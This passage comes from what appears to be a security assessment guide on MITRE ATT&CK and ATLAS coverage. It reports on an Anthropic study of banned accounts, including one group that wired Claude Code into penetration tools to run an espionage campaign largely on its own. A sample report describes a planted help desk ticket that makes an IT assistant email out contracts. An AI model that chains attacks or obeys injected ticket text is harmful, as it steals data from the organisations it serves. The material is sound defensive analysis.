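There seems to be no published test of whether people apply ATLAS labels consistently. The closest is in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), which sorts attacks on language models into a grid of four attacker targets and six methods. Two people who classified the same 115 attacks chose the same cell 86.1% of the time, and kappa for the finer categories was 0.70. A language model that reclassified 200 attacks matched the original target for 94.5% of them but the exact cell for only 80.5%. An attacker's target may therefore be easier to agree on than the method.

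That result might not carry over to ATLAS, which is larger and lists some techniques under several tactics. MITRE labelled one of the two Copilot attacks "indirect" and the other "triggered", which suggests that even specialists will sometimes differ. Combining both frameworks into one figure requires further judgement. Because so few official links exist between them, *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) had to match 300 of its 333 ATT&CK techniques to ATLAS by inference.

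A team can measure its own consistency in an afternoon by having two analysts label the same 30 rows separately and then comparing the results. If the analysts differ on eight rows, a change of a few points in coverage probably means little.

#### Ambiguous techniques

Even when everyone agrees on the label, the logs may not show whether an attack took place. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025), a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, calls a technique *ambiguous* when the observable evidence can't establish intent. Its example is discovering a computer's network settings, as with ipconfig.

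They recommend three kinds of context: intelligence about current threats, details of the event itself (who did it, what they did, when and where), and other techniques that occurred around the same time. The third kind suits an agent well. An email from the assistant is ambiguous on its own, but much more suspicious if the assistant has just read a stranger's ticket and searched for contracts.

A coverage table should therefore have separate columns for recording an event and recognising an attack. Cunningham and Feffer (2026) make a similar distinction when they score log sources in *Context to Confidence*. A source can record the right behaviour and still score badly because it is noisy, slow or easy to evade, or because it gives little indication of intent.

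### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Counting techniques is also a poor way to judge attackers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to map to ATT&CK, so the sample isn't representative of all banned accounts or of attackers in general. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques and mapped them to ATT&CK version 18, which produced 13,873 observations.

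Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, so a technique count would have shown no change.

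The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. Technical skill had a similarly weak correlation with the rest of the score (r = 0.28). What the attacker used the model for mattered more. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this difference may come from the score itself, because Anthropic designed it to give such activities a high weight.

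#### The missing terms for autonomous chaining

The clearest example is GTG-1002, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It had the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group connected Claude Code to standard penetration-testing tools and built software around it so the model could run a command, read the result and choose the next step. The model moved from reconnaissance to data theft with little human direction.

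Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK has identifiers for each of those steps but none for the way the model chained them together. It also has none for a model that changes its plan during an attack or acts without human intervention. They are discussing with MITRE their proposal to add categories that span the existing techniques. The AI techniques MITRE has since added in version 20 still describe single actions.

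A new technique may be the wrong way to fill this gap, because chaining, like speed, is a property of a whole attack path, and a single matrix cell can't record a sequence. A team can already record the order of steps in an attack path. It could add two fields to each link: the time between steps, and whether a person or a model chose the next step. Outsiders often can't tell which one chose, though. Anthropic could because it had the conversations, but a victim may have only a series of fast commands.

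#### What the study implies for AI components

The attackers in this study used AI to help carry out attacks, rather than targeting it or using it as a route in. The study therefore can't show how often attackers target assistants, retrieval stores or agents, or which ATLAS techniques they prefer, and the rise from 33.5% to 56.1% isn't a rise in attacks on AI components.

Taking comfort from what is rare in the data is equally risky. Guru and colleagues saw little container escape or cloud manipulation, but they recorded only what people asked Claude to help with. An attacker on path B might break out of the room-booking container without asking a model for help.

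The study is relevant to the parts of an assessment that cover conventional systems. If attackers can move from one step to the next without waiting for a person, those systems need automatic limits as much as agents do. But the 832 accounts provide no evidence about what a company's own agent might do after a prompt injection.

### What to report to management

Managers need to know which serious attacks would still work and what it would cost to stop them. A percentage alone invites a different reading. Staff at a cyber-risk company told Virkud and colleagues that some customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". A short report on the IT assistant could instead contain the following:

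| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attack paths | A tested control stops one of the three known paths |
| Most serious open path | A stranger's help desk ticket can make the assistant email out contracts; this worked in 9 of 300 test runs |
| Decision needed | Stop copying outsiders' tickets into the retrieval store; the assistant will lose some useful answers |
| Coverage | 15 of 20 in-scope techniques, using ATT&CK 20.1 and the July 2026 release of ATLAS; the team has tested 9 of the 15 this quarter |
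| Change since the last report | One new control; two techniques added by MITRE |
| Unknown | The model's publisher has supplied no evidence about its training data |

The coverage row is still worth including because it helps the team find gaps and plan its work. The report should list the raw counts, the framework versions and the number of tested detections beside it. When a catalogue changes, the team should calculate the figure against the old release to see whether the defences have improved, and against the new one to set a baseline for the next report.

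Test dates also matter because a change in log format can break a detection. Listing the dropped techniques alongside the coverage figure makes it harder to raise the percentage by quietly narrowing the scope.

Managers will often ask how the company compares with others. A team can't answer that honestly from coverage percentages, because each company's figure is based on different scopes, products and labelling habits. The team can compare the company's position with last quarter's, or run the same planted-ticket test on two assistants the company is considering buying.
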